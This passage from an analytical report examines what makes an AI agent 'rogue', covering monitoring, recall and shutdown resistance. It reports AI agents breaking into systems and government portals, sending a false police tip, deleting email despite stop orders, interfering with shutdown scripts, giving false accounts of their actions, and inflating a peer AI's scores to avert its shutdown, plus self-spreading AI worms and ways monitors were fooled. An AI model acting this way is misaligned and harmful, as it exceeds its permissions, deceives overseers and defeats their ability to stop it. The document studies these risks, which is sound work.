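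Anthropic then tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three intrusions it had disclosed in July. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Monitors that examine a model's reasoning afterwards would have caught two of the intrusions but missed the one by Mythos 5, because they relied on its reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Anthropic's staff had been too ready to accept the same explanation in July. If a monitor of this second kind had been in place, the Mythos 5 agent would have counted as monitored and therefore not rogue, even though it was the one whose behaviour worried Anthropic most.

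### A police tip and a Medicare portal

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. According to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the model wrote that it might have information about the case and said, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." It left the name and contact fields blank.

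The website's records showed the tip marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to the police. The police first heard about it from Anthropic on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the model sent it. Anthropic had taken more than two months to discover the tip, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

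Anthropic published the case on 9 October along with other unintended actions by Claude, some of them on US government websites. It said most were forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations.

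The Australian case involved an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages released in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government health agency, the agent turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) says this could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

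OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. It waited until 10 September to email Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later during a daily check. The prime minister's office didn't hear about the incident until nine days after OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, and admitted that it should have handled its response better.

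### How long discovery took

| Incident | When the agent acted | Time until the developer knew | When the developer notified those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test intrusion by early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Six to eight months | By September |
| Earliest of the three intrusions disclosed in July | April | About three to four months | From 27 July |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | More than two months | 7 October, after 81 days |
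| Access to Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | At most 54 days | 10 September, after 83 days |

Poor monitoring accounts for only part of the delay in Australia. OpenAI knew about the incident for at least 29 days before it told the agency, and closer monitoring would not have shortened that wait.

The table also misrepresents how long companies usually take to detect incidents. It omits the quickest detections, because a monitor that blocks an action immediately leaves nothing for a later review to find, and it omits any incidents that nobody has found yet. Anthropic's first search missed the January intrusion, and the company found it only because it was gathering files for someone else.

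### Unmonitored and harmless

Most programs on an ordinary computer run without anyone examining what they do, and people don't call them rogue. It is uncertain how many deployed AI agents run the same way, but if most do, calling every unmonitored agent rogue would mean applying the word to ordinary software.

Anthropic's review allows a rough estimate of the error rate in one setting. If nobody had properly examined any of the 141,006 test runs at the time, all of them would have counted as rogue under this criterion. Six of them, or about one in 23,500, took part in the three intrusions. The proportion is probably even lower among agents that book meetings or sort invoices, because the models in these runs might have had internet access and many had instructions to break into something. The six include only the most serious cases, so counting smaller harms would raise the proportion, but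 it would have to rise enormously before a lack of monitoring became a useful sign of danger.

A defender of the criterion could limit it to agents that can do serious damage. That would remove many of the false positives, including the dental practice's reminder agent while the employee who reads its reports is on holiday. But whether an agent can do serious damage depends largely on what it can reach. If the test machines had been offline, as Anthropic thought, the same models could have run unmonitored without breaking into anyone's systems.

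A working monitor isn't enough to make an agent safe. The person who receives the alert must also be willing to intervene and able to do so in time. MJ Rathbun's operator wasn't willing to intervene, and nobody at Knight Capital was able to act in time.

### How long a fault can run

The best reply to these objections is that monitoring limits how long a fault can continue. An unmonitored agent may be no more likely to go wrong than a monitored one, but if it does, nobody will step in. Most of the intrusions in Anthropic's tests took many hours, so there was time for someone to intervene. In the January run, the clearest example, the model was trying to give up, and a person who had seen this could have ended the session before it broke into anything. Even limited monitoring helped when PyPI's automatic checks removed the malicious package after about an hour. Without them, more than 15 systems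 might have installed it.

The test runs ended long before anyone at Anthropic looked at them, so the months of delay in the table did not prolong the attacks. But the delay left the victims unaware that they needed to change stolen credentials or repair the weaknesses that had let Claude in, and it left the tests connected to the internet. According to SecurityWeek, the January agent reached the internet by the same route as an agent in one of the incidents disclosed earlier. If someone had read the January transcript that month, Anthropic and Irregular could have closed that route before April.

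A company needs live monitoring to cut an incident short and prompt review afterwards to prevent the next one. Neither helps much when an agent can do serious damage in a single step. The agent that erased PocketOS's database needed only one key and one deletion, so an alert a minute later would have come too late to stop it. For actions like that, the agent's permissions matter more than monitoring.

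## Is an agent rogue when nobody can recall it?

By the recall criterion, an agent is rogue if nobody can stop every running copy of it and keep it from starting again. Watching an agent misbehave is of little use to someone who can't stop it. Suppose a stray copy of a dental practice's reminder agent sends messages to patients, who forward them all to the practice. The practice then knows what the copy is doing, but if the IT firm has lost the password, neither of them can switch it off.

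### What recall requires

To recall an agent, people must first find every copy. Even a single company can miss one, as Knight Capital did when it left old code running on one server. They then need authority over each machine or technical access to it, preferably both. Police with a court order have the right to switch a machine off but may still lack the password. Finally, they must prevent a restart. Many servers automatically relaunch a program that stops, and a routine backup can restore a deleted one. An agent that got in through a security flaw can return the same way until someone fixes the flaw.

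An agent that resists being stopped can make each of these steps harder, but recall often fails without resistance because there are too many copies. If each attempt to clean a machine has a 99 per cent chance of success, the chance of removing every copy is about 82 per cent with 20 machines and below 1 per cent with 500. One surviving copy may not matter unless it can reproduce, in which case it may undo the cleanup.

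### Four places an agent can run

A company can usually recall an agent quickly from its own servers, because it controls the machines and should know what runs on them. When recall fails, the likely causes are forgotten copies and automatic restarts.

Someone may instead rent machines under a false name. The hosting company can switch off any machine it owns, but it has to know which one is running the agent. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an online essay from March 2026, points out that an agent of this kind looks like any other small web application that sends queries to a language model. Even after the company finds the agent, the agent's owner can open another account under another name.

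If the agent has spread to many compromised machines, their owners may not know it is there, and whoever finds a copy may have no right to remove it. The machines may also be in different countries. In an experiment described in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a model copied itself through a chain of four machines on three continents after a single prompt, with no further human help. Removing all the copies in a real incident like that could require several governments to cooperate.

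The model in that experiment was open-weight, meaning that its developer had published its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Developers can't take weights back once other people have downloaded them. People can still stop a particular agent that runs on such a model, so it matters whether the criterion applies to the model or to the agent. If it applied to the model, a timetable assistant running on one computer in a school office would be rogue, even though any of the staff could unplug the computer. It makes more sense to apply the criterion to the agent, meaning the model together with its instructions, memory and tools. Even then, anyone who has a copy of all of these can start the agent again.

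| Where the agent runs | Finding every copy | Authority or access | Preventing a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's servers | Usually easy | The company has both | Remove automatic restarts and old backups |
| Rented machines, false name | Hard, because it looks like an ordinary customer | The hosting company has both once it knows where to look | The owner can open a new account |
| Many compromised machines | Hard, and the number may be growing | Divided among the machines' owners | Close the flaws that let it in |
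| Private machines, open weights | Almost impossible if copies stay offline | Divided among the machines' owners | Anyone who has kept the files can start again |

### A self-spreading program on a closed network

The third and fourth situations can occur together. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, built at the University of Toronto and partner institutions. Earlier worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so people could halt them by repairing the flaws those attacks exploited. This one uses an open-weight language model to devise an attack for each machine it targets. It runs the model on any captured machine that is powerful enough, and weaker captured machines send their queries there. The worm doesn't use an AI company's service, so no company can stop it by cutting off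 access. It also has no central machine whose removal would halt the rest.

The team released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated virtual network of 33 machines. On average it took full control of 23 machines and started working copies of itself on 20. Fewer than half of its attacks succeeded, but copies kept trying the machines that others had failed to enter. The worm took about five days to reach half the network from a single starting point. A clean-up that missed one copy and left the flaws open might therefore have to be repeated within a week.

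The conditions favoured the worm. Every machine had at least one known weakness, none ran antivirus software or other active defences, and each could reach all the others. However, Guan and colleagues deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding. They also point out that five days is slow for a worm and gives defenders time to respond, but they expect faster models to shorten that time.

The researchers could presumably have recalled the worm, because every machine it could reach was inside their own laboratory. The same program might have been impossible for anyone to recall on the internet, and a test of the program alone would not reveal this difference.

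### Agents that copy their instructions and not their model

The Toronto worm has to install a whole language model on some of the machines it captures. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents that have much less to move. In OpenClaw, the software that ran MJ Rathbun, about 50 kilobytes of text files distinguish one agent from another. Everything else is either public software or a model that an AI company provides over the internet. An agent with access to its user's cloud account could rent a server, install OpenClaw and upload its files in about a second. In the essay's harmless example, a user called Alice tells her agent to copy itself, and it does so while she sleeps. This becomes dangerous when Alice isn't paying attention or the copy ends up somewhere she can't control.

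The essay lists four ways to stop such agents, each with a weakness:

- A hosting company can close the server, unless the agent is hard to find or runs on a network that no single company controls.
- An AI company can refuse to answer the agent's queries, but the agent can switch to another company's model.
- Banks and card companies can cut off its money, but cryptocurrency is harder to block.
- Someone can use a security flaw to disable the software, until its developers repair the flaw.

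MJ Rathbun already switched between several companies' models, so none of them could have stopped it alone by refusing service.

*Personality Self-Replicators* prompted a disagreement about how much power this leaves to AI companies. One reader argued that the companies couldn't stop an agent that could fall back on its own open-weight model. The author replied that the first wave of these agents probably wouldn't do much harm, because open-weight models were still bad at long tasks, so the agents would depend on a few companies that could cut them off. The Toronto experiment supports the reader. Only three months later, a small open-weight model kept a worm spreading for a week, though it needed a good deal of purpose-built software. Another reader, who ran an OpenClaw agent, had more practical doubts, because capable models were expensive and the agent kept asking for permission. An agent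 that can't pay its bills will stop without anyone having to recall it.

A reader in the same discussion argued that a partial recall can be worse than none. When copies differ, an incomplete clean-up removes the ones that are easiest to stop and leaves the rest room to spread, much as an unfinished course of antibiotics can leave resistant bacteria. The reader concluded that nobody should try a measure without being reasonably sure that it would stop every such agent in its niche. The essay's author agreed for cases where the agents were numerous and varied enough for selection to operate. This risk justifies thorough preparation, but it is a poor reason to leave an agent running while it defrauds people.

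Copies that edit their own files also make it harder to say what "every copy" means. After several rounds of editing, a descendant might have different instructions and a different model from the original. Whoever orders the recall would have to decide whether it still counted as a copy.

### Recallable by whom?

An agent that its owner can't stop may be easy for someone else to stop. If the dental practice can prove to the hosting company that the stray copy is its own, the company can switch it off without the password. MJ Rathbun's operator could have stopped it at any time, but its victim could not. If an agent counted as rogue whenever its owner couldn't recall it, the practice's copy would be rogue even though customer support could resolve the problem. The definition would cover nearly every agent if it depended on whether victims could recall it instead.

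Governments can sometimes authorise a recall when nobody else can. In 2011 American courts allowed the FBI to delete Coreflood, a criminal program that recorded what people typed, from infected computers whose owners had consented in writing. The operation cut the number of infected machines by about 90 per cent in the United States and 75 per cent worldwide, which was a great success for an operation of this kind but not a complete recall. In a larger operation in 2021, police from eight countries seized the servers of Emotet, another criminal program, and made arrests, but it was spreading again within a year, according to *Personality Self-Replicators*.

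The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require each AI company to have a shutdown point. This could work well against agents that depend on the company's servers, but it would not stop a worm that carries its own model.

"Nobody can recall it" has to mean that nobody can recall the agent without unacceptable consequences. Taken literally, the phrase would describe almost no agent, since people could stop nearly any program by switching off every computer in the world.

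### A worm that outlived its operators

Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, infected millions of Windows computers in more than 190 countries. Its operators could send the machines instructions until security specialists redirected the machines' requests to a server of their own, known as a sinkhole. Using the sinkhole's records, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) found in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* that nearly a million machines still carried the worm six years after the sinkhole began operating, even though the attackers had abandoned it.

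The specialists had no trouble finding copies, because infected machines kept contacting the sinkhole. But the specialists didn't own the machines, and many of the owners had little reason to act. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers may have thought the worm too small a threat to be worth removing once its operators had lost control of it. Australia, Germany and Ireland ran national programmes to help people clean their computers, but the researchers found no evidence that such programmes had helped. According to The Register (2015), they found that differences between countries had more to do with factors such as technological development and the use of unlicensed software.

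The leftover copies of Conficker still posed some risk. About 284,000 of the machines were also infected with GameOver Zeus, another criminal program, and neglected machines attract further attacks. But Conficker did far less damage without its operators than it could have done with them.

The comparison with AI agents is weakest here. Conficker depended on its operators for new instructions, so using a sinkhole to cut it off from them removed most of the danger. A sinkhole would do little to stop the Toronto worm, which devises its own attacks and would keep running without outside instructions.

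### Loss of control

Recall also underlies the best-known definition of loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as general-purpose AI systems coming to operate "outside of anyone's control", where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". A system therefore doesn't meet the definition if somebody can easily recall it by stopping every copy and keeping them all stopped.

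An agent that nobody can recall may still be under someone's control. For example, an attacker might still be able to give orders to a worm after it had spread to more machines than anyone could clean.

Other definitions depend less on recall. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. An agent that caused a catastrophe in one minute and then stopped could meet this definition, but it would not meet the one in the *International AI Safety Report*, because there would be no control left to regain.

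In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities needed for loss of control, but not at a level that would allow it. One obstacle was that models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. By June, models in two experiments had avoided such checks by breaking into machines instead of renting them. Nobody seriously tried to stop the spread in either experiment, and the *International AI Safety Report* treats the ability to defeat such attempts as one of the requirements for loss of control.

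### Emergency responses

Two recent works consider what governments could do once ordinary recall had failed. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme measures the US government could use against an AI that had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. Vermeer chose measures that might have global reach and that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice, which excludes milder ones such as cutting the power to a particular data centre.

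The first measure is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take around 150 explosions. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and nobody can know how much damage it would do without trying. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war. If the AI survived, people would have to fight it after losing much of their own power and communications.

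Vermeer also considers shutting down the internet. One method is to disable the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organisations that run these servers are headquartered in the United States, so this may be easier than the alternatives. Most lookups would probably fail after a day, but the system exists for human convenience, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Another method is to make the largest network operators withdraw the routes that carry traffic between networks, but most of these operators are probably outside the United States. Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still, because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 undersea cables in operation or planned. Any of these methods would at best contain the AI. People would then have to remove it from each machine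 without the internet to help them coordinate.

The last measure is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. Some would multiply and use up the computing power it needed, while others would find and delete it. The programs sent to delete it might have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue one had to scavenge for computing power. However, a program with enough freedom to succeed might itself be impossible to control.

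Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work against an AI that has already spread worldwide. Defensive AI programs seem somewhat more promising than the other two measures but remain speculative. Countries that had planned together before a crisis would have better options than one country acting alone. The lack of a reliable remedy also makes prevention more important. The study is preliminary and its pessimism applies to the worst case, so it doesn't show that governments would be helpless against an agent on a few hundred machines.

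*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) offers a framework for responding to less hopeless cases as well. It adopts the definition in the *International AI Safety Report* and separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. Governments need a plan for regaining control in the first kind of case. In the second, they can only make the situation less likely in advance, for instance by fitting power stations with shutdown controls that no software can override.

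Gruetzemacher divides the response into containment, which stops the AI from operating freely, and neutralization, which removes it for good. If people restore the networks before neutralizing the AI, it can operate freely again. A hostile system might have left dormant copies on ordinary people's devices that could restart after the emergency. The surest remedy would be to replace the affected equipment or leave it disconnected indefinitely, at enormous expense. Conficker's sinkhole contained the worm, but six years of cleanup did not neutralize it.

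The framework also recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt trading when share prices collapse, for accidents such as automated systems reacting to one another too fast for people to intervene. It recommends deliberate escalation against a hostile AI, from isolating particular systems to shutting down networks and finally cutting the power. Cutting the power could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

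Gruetzemacher counts it as an accident when a society becomes so dependent on AI that it can't collectively decide to switch it off. People in that society might have a complete list of the copies and control of every machine, but recall would still fail because they couldn't bear to do without the AI.

Timing is a problem for all these plans. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after an AI escapes when it still depends on a few identifiable machines. Recalling it is easiest then, but officials also have the least evidence that they need to. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and warned that containment may not work if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

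### Recall and danger

A program can be impossible to recall without being very dangerous, so this criterion can produce false positives. The leftover copies of the Conficker worm are close to being one. An agent that only posted weather forecasts from thousands of forgotten machines would be a clearer example.

False negatives are easier to find. PocketOS could have shut down its coding agent at any time, but that would not have restored the live database the agent had deleted. According to Rogue AI Agent Tracker (2026), a website that scores such incidents, the agent deleted the backups too. Anthropic could also have ended any of its test runs. The most prominent incidents of 2026 involved agents that somebody could have recalled, so those agents would not have counted as rogue under this criterion.

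It is also hard to tell whether an agent meets the criterion. A recall has clearly failed if a copy reappears, but if none does, one may still be lying dormant. The police who took down Emotet could reasonably have believed for months that they had succeeded. A company can rehearse a recall by switching off every copy it knows about and looking for further activity, but this may not reveal the copies it doesn't know about.

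The criterion is more useful before an agent starts running. A deployer can check whether it has a complete list of copies, whether it controls every machine they run on, and whether the agent has the permissions it would need to rent a server or copy its own files elsewhere. If the deployer has misjudged the agent, being able to recall it gives them a chance to correct the mistake and limit the harm, though none of these checks shows that the agent will behave well. The weather agent is harmless today, but nobody could recall it if someone found a way to give it new instructions.

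## Is an agent rogue when it resists being shut down?

By the shutdown criterion, an agent is rogue only if it acts in a way that prevents or delays its shutdown. If a dental practice's reminder agent keeps running only because the IT firm has lost the password needed to stop it, the agent is not rogue by this criterion, because it did nothing to cause the delay.

### Resistance and failure to comply

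An agent can ignore a stop order without resisting it. Suppose the practice's receptionist tells the reminder agent to stop, and it sends forty more reminders. There are at least three explanations that involve no resistance:

- The order was lost. The agent received it, but the software later trimmed the agent's record of the conversation and dropped that line.
- The instructions conflict. The IT firm told the agent to fill every cancelled slot before closing time, and it can't do that and also stop.
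- The software has a fault. The receptionist's message is waiting in a queue that the agent won't read until it has finished.

An agent would be resisting shutdown if it read the order and then started a second copy of itself to carry on. One way to find out why an agent kept running is to change one thing and try again. If the agent lost the order, it should stop when someone repeats it. If its instructions conflict, telling it which comes first should help, and if the software is at fault, repairing it should help.

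Resistance is hardest to identify when an instruction to finish a task conflicts with an instruction to shut down. An agent that simply keeps working has chosen one instruction over the other, but if it interferes with its own shutdown so that it can finish, it is resisting, even though the conflict explains why.

### The agent that kept deleting email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, lost control of an agent that was sorting her email. She was using OpenClaw, the same software that ran MJ Rathbun. The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. She then gave it access to her real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to.

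A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, OpenClaw replaces the earlier part with a shorter version. This is called compaction. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger it, and she explained afterwards that the agent had lost her original instruction during compaction.

The agent began deleting emails in bulk. A screenshot that Willison (2026) describes shows Yue asking at 6:00 pm what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, including one to bin everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of emails to keep. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed its processes.

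Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, quotes Kate Crawford telling a conference that it had deleted the entire inbox, which is hard to reconcile with the list of emails to keep. Krueger (2026), in *Rogue AI is already here*, cited the incident as one of three examples from recent weeks and wrote that AI systems were "literally going rogue, disobeying instructions, and resisting shutdown."

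The lost instruction explains why the agent started deleting without permission, but not why it carried on after Yue told it to stop, because she sent those messages later. The likely explanation is in OpenClaw's code, which checks each incoming message against a list of stop phrases and ends the agent's run if the whole message matches one. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a record of a change to the code, indicates that the earlier list consisted of single words such as "stop", "abort" and "exit". None of Yue's three commands was on it. If she had sent the word "stop" by itself, the agent would probably have stopped.

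Within days, OpenClaw (2026) released a version that recognised "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", with or without exclamation marks. The release notes don't mention Yue, but the current list in OpenClaw's *FAQ* contains all three of her commands.

A message that matched nothing on the list went to the agent as ordinary conversation. By default, an earlier version of OpenClaw held such messages until the current run ended. OpenClaw's *Command queue*, a later guide, describes a default of passing them on between steps. If Yue's copy used the earlier default, the model did not receive her orders while it was deleting her email.

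So the agent probably started deleting because it had lost an instruction, and continued because of a software fault. Conflicting instructions may also have contributed. Yue had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but wondered whether she had missed one. Nothing she published shows the agent doing anything to keep itself running, and killing its processes stopped it.

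Afterwards the agent agreed that it had broken her instruction, apologised and said it had saved a rule to get approval in future. Krueger mentions this admission, but it is poor evidence of what went wrong, because language models can produce a plausible account of their own behaviour whether or not it is accurate.

### Why an agent might resist

In theory, an agent that is trying to finish a task has a reason to resist shutdown even if it has no wish to survive, because being switched off will usually prevent it from finishing. Avoiding shutdown is a means to that end, which researchers call an instrumental goal.

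Suppose an agent values finishing its task at *u* and gets nothing if someone stops it first. Resisting always works, but the effort or risk involved reduces what it gets by *c*. The agent ends up with *u* − *c* if it resists, so it gains by resisting whenever *u* is greater than *c*. With *u* = 10 and *c* = 2, it gains 8. The calculation is the same whether the task is harmless, like solving arithmetic problems, or harmful, like planning a bank robbery.

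Resistance may fail. If it succeeds with probability *p*, it is worth *pu* − *c* on average. With the same values for *u* and *c*, an agent with an even chance of success gains an average of 3 by resisting, but an agent with a one-in-ten chance loses an average of 1 and does better to comply.

A developer could try to solve the problem by training the agent to value obedience. Suppose that obeying a stop order is worth *s* to the agent and that resistance always works. The agent now obeys if *s* is greater than *u* − *c*, which is 8 in the example. If *s* is greater than 10, however, the agent would rather receive a stop order than finish its task, so it has a reason to provoke one. If *s* is 9, the agent obeys any order it receives but would be better off by 1 if none came. It therefore has a reason to keep people from sending one, for instance by hiding a mistake, as long as doing so reduces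 its payoff by less than 1.

The argument assumes that the agent chooses actions for their results, at least roughly, instead of repeating habits from its training. The agent must also recognise that someone is about to stop it and that this will leave the task unfinished, and it must have some means of resisting. Finally, it must treat being stopped as a loss, which it might not do if it could resume the next day or if another copy could finish the work. Today's agents meet these conditions to varying degrees, so finding out how often they will resist takes experiments as well as the argument.

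### Palisade's shutdown experiments

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, published the best-known experiments in July 2025 as *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*. It gave each model simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the model received a notice that the computer would shut down. The model could allow the shutdown and leave the problems unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown program and carry on.

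In the first experiments, OpenAI's o3 interfered with its shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. Palisade then added an instruction telling the models to allow themselves to be shut down, but three OpenAI models still interfered in some runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time they were given this instruction. Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus never interfered, whether or not they were given it.

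Some readers objected that the instructions conflicted, because a model couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. Palisade tried clearer wordings, which made interference less common but didn't eliminate it. Codex-mini interfered in 47 per cent of runs when told to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task". The strongest wording gave this instruction priority over all others. OpenAI's models often interfered even when the instructions were very clear.

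The models also interfered more often when Palisade moved the instruction from the user's message to the developer's, even though OpenAI trains its models to give more weight to an application's developer than to its users.

Palisade also looked for a survival drive. When it asked the models to allow "the machine", instead of "yourself", to be shut down, only o3 interfered less often. When it warned the models that this was their only copy and they would never run again, all of them interfered substantially more. Palisade cautioned that the scenario was unrealistic and that the models had probably recognised it as fiction.

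When Palisade asked the models to explain their behavior, many acknowledged the interference and said they had needed to finish the task. Others gave false accounts. One reported that it had followed an instruction to override the shutdown, when it had been told to do the opposite.

A reader then ran a test that produced evidence against a survival drive. The prompt told models that they would earn points for finishing the task, but that if they received a shutdown notice, they would earn points only for shutting down. Adding a warning much like Palisade's, that the model would never run again, made no appreciable difference to how often models avoided shutdown. In the earlier calculation, the reader had raised *s*, the value of obeying, and the prospect of never running again did little to offset it.

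### Google DeepMind's reply

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describe a similar test, which they ran mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The third maths problem came with a notice that asking for the next one would shut the model down. To comply, the model had to ask for the next problem anyway. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that unclear instructions explained resistance to shutdown better than a survival drive did.

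With no instruction about shutdown, the model complied with shutdown in 7 per cent of 1,000 runs. When the researchers warned it that a shutdown message might come and told it to comply, compliance rose to 84 per cent. When they said this instruction took precedence over all others, compliance rose to 100 per cent, and it stayed there when they added that the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one.

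When the shutdown was moved to after the model had submitted its answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini complied every time, even with the original, less clear instructions. The instrumental argument predicts this for an agent that wants only to finish its task, because the shutdown can no longer prevent it from finishing. An agent that valued its own survival would still have had a reason to resist.

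BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a small project from December 2025, repeated part of both studies. It found that o4-mini interfered with shutdown in about 15 per cent of 100 runs when given one of Palisade's instructions, and in none of another 100 runs when the wording was modelled on Google DeepMind's.

| Test | Model | Instruction about shutdown | Runs in which the model did not comply |
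|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade | o3 | None | 79% |
| Palisade | codex-mini | Allow it even if the task is unfinished | 47% |
| BlueDot | o4-mini | Allow it even if the task is unfinished | About 15% |
| BlueDot | o4-mini | Allowing it comes first | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 93% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Allow it | 16% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini | Allowing it comes first | 0% |

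The percentages from different teams are not directly comparable. Palisade and BlueDot counted only successful interference as resistance. Google DeepMind counted a run as a failure to comply unless the model immediately requested the next problem, so a model that tried to save its answers first had failed. Some runs may have counted as failures because the model did nothing, treating inaction as the way to accept a shutdown. This difference in method helps explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time in Palisade's tests but only 84 per cent of the time in Google DeepMind's.

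A model that never fails in 1,000 runs could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, or about 3,000 failures in a million stop orders. Google DeepMind acknowledges that resistance might reappear with more runs or in a modified test.

### What remains in dispute

Palisade agrees with much of this. It had presented a survival drive as one hypothesis and found it mostly unconvincing, and it also thinks the models interfered largely to finish their task. But Google DeepMind's instruction did not eliminate resistance in every model Palisade tested. When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clearer wordings in its own test, they worked less well than Google DeepMind's instruction.

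Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* describes most such experiments as existence proofs, which show that a model can behave in some way under certain conditions but reveal little about when or why it will. Finding a wording that prevents the behaviour has similar limits, because a deployer has to think of that wording in advance and do the same for every other undesirable shortcut an agent might find.

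People also disagree about whether the original instructions were ambiguous. One reader of Google DeepMind's post compared them to telling someone taking a maths quiz to let go of their pen if anyone comes to take it. It would be odd for that person to hide the pen. One of the researchers replied that an escape room was a better comparison. If a voice announced that picking up a key would end the game early, players might well assume that getting round the announcement was part of the puzzle. Gemini's written reasoning gives this some support. In 89 per cent of the runs where it failed to comply despite an advance warning, its reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

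The deeper disagreement is about whether it matters that the models were only trying to finish a task. Another reader argued that this was worrying in itself, because a model that works out on its own that shutdown would interfere with its task is using the reasoning that could lead a more capable model to seek power. It can repeat that reasoning with each new task, without any lasting wish to survive. The researcher who replied was less concerned as long as people could set a model's priorities in plain language, and saw more danger in a model with long-term goals of its own, which such instructions might not override.

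The researcher's position seems right about the maths test, where a sentence or two was enough to change the outcome. It is less reassuring about an agent like Yue's, which lost a clear instruction she had given it in plain language.

### Newer models

These percentages describe models from 2025, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable. The later evidence is less complete. In February 2026, Palisade Research demonstrated shutdown resistance in a robot controlled by a language model. In simulated trials, telling the model to allow shutdown made resistance less common but did not eliminate it.

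Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes an experiment on models from late 2025, in which a model's work could get another AI shut down. Gemini 3 Pro marked the other AI's wrong answers as correct, reasoning that this would lift the other AI's score above the threshold for shutdown. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to do tasks that would get the other AI shut down. Neither model was protecting itself, so neither would count as rogue under a criterion limited to an agent's own shutdown. Under that criterion, two agents could protect each other from shutdown without either counting as rogue.

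Some evidence from 2026 points against shutdown resistance. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task in January, and METR found no egregious bids for long-term power outside artificial scenarios. Neither case tested how a model responds to a stop order, so they provide little evidence of how often these models would resist one.

### Resistance and danger

Read literally, the criterion covers a lot of harmless software. A word processor delays its own shutdown when it asks whether to save a document, and so does an agent that finishes writing a file to avoid corrupting it. The criterion needs an exception for short delays that the person ordering the shutdown would accept.

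The criterion also needs to specify who is trying to stop the agent. If a burglar tried to switch off an agent that watches for intruders, its owner would want it to resist. A dental practice's reminder agent should ignore a patient who tells it to stop sending reminders to other patients. Resistance is a problem when the order comes from someone with the right to give it, and an agent may have trouble telling who has that right.

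Even real resistance can be harmless. The models in Palisade's experiments were trying to finish easy maths problems on an isolated computer. Palisade judged in July 2025 that the models of the time posed no significant threat, because they couldn't carry out long plans. If an agent makes a clumsy attempt to stay on and someone can still shut it down, the main harm is inconvenience. The attempt also warns the developer that something is wrong.

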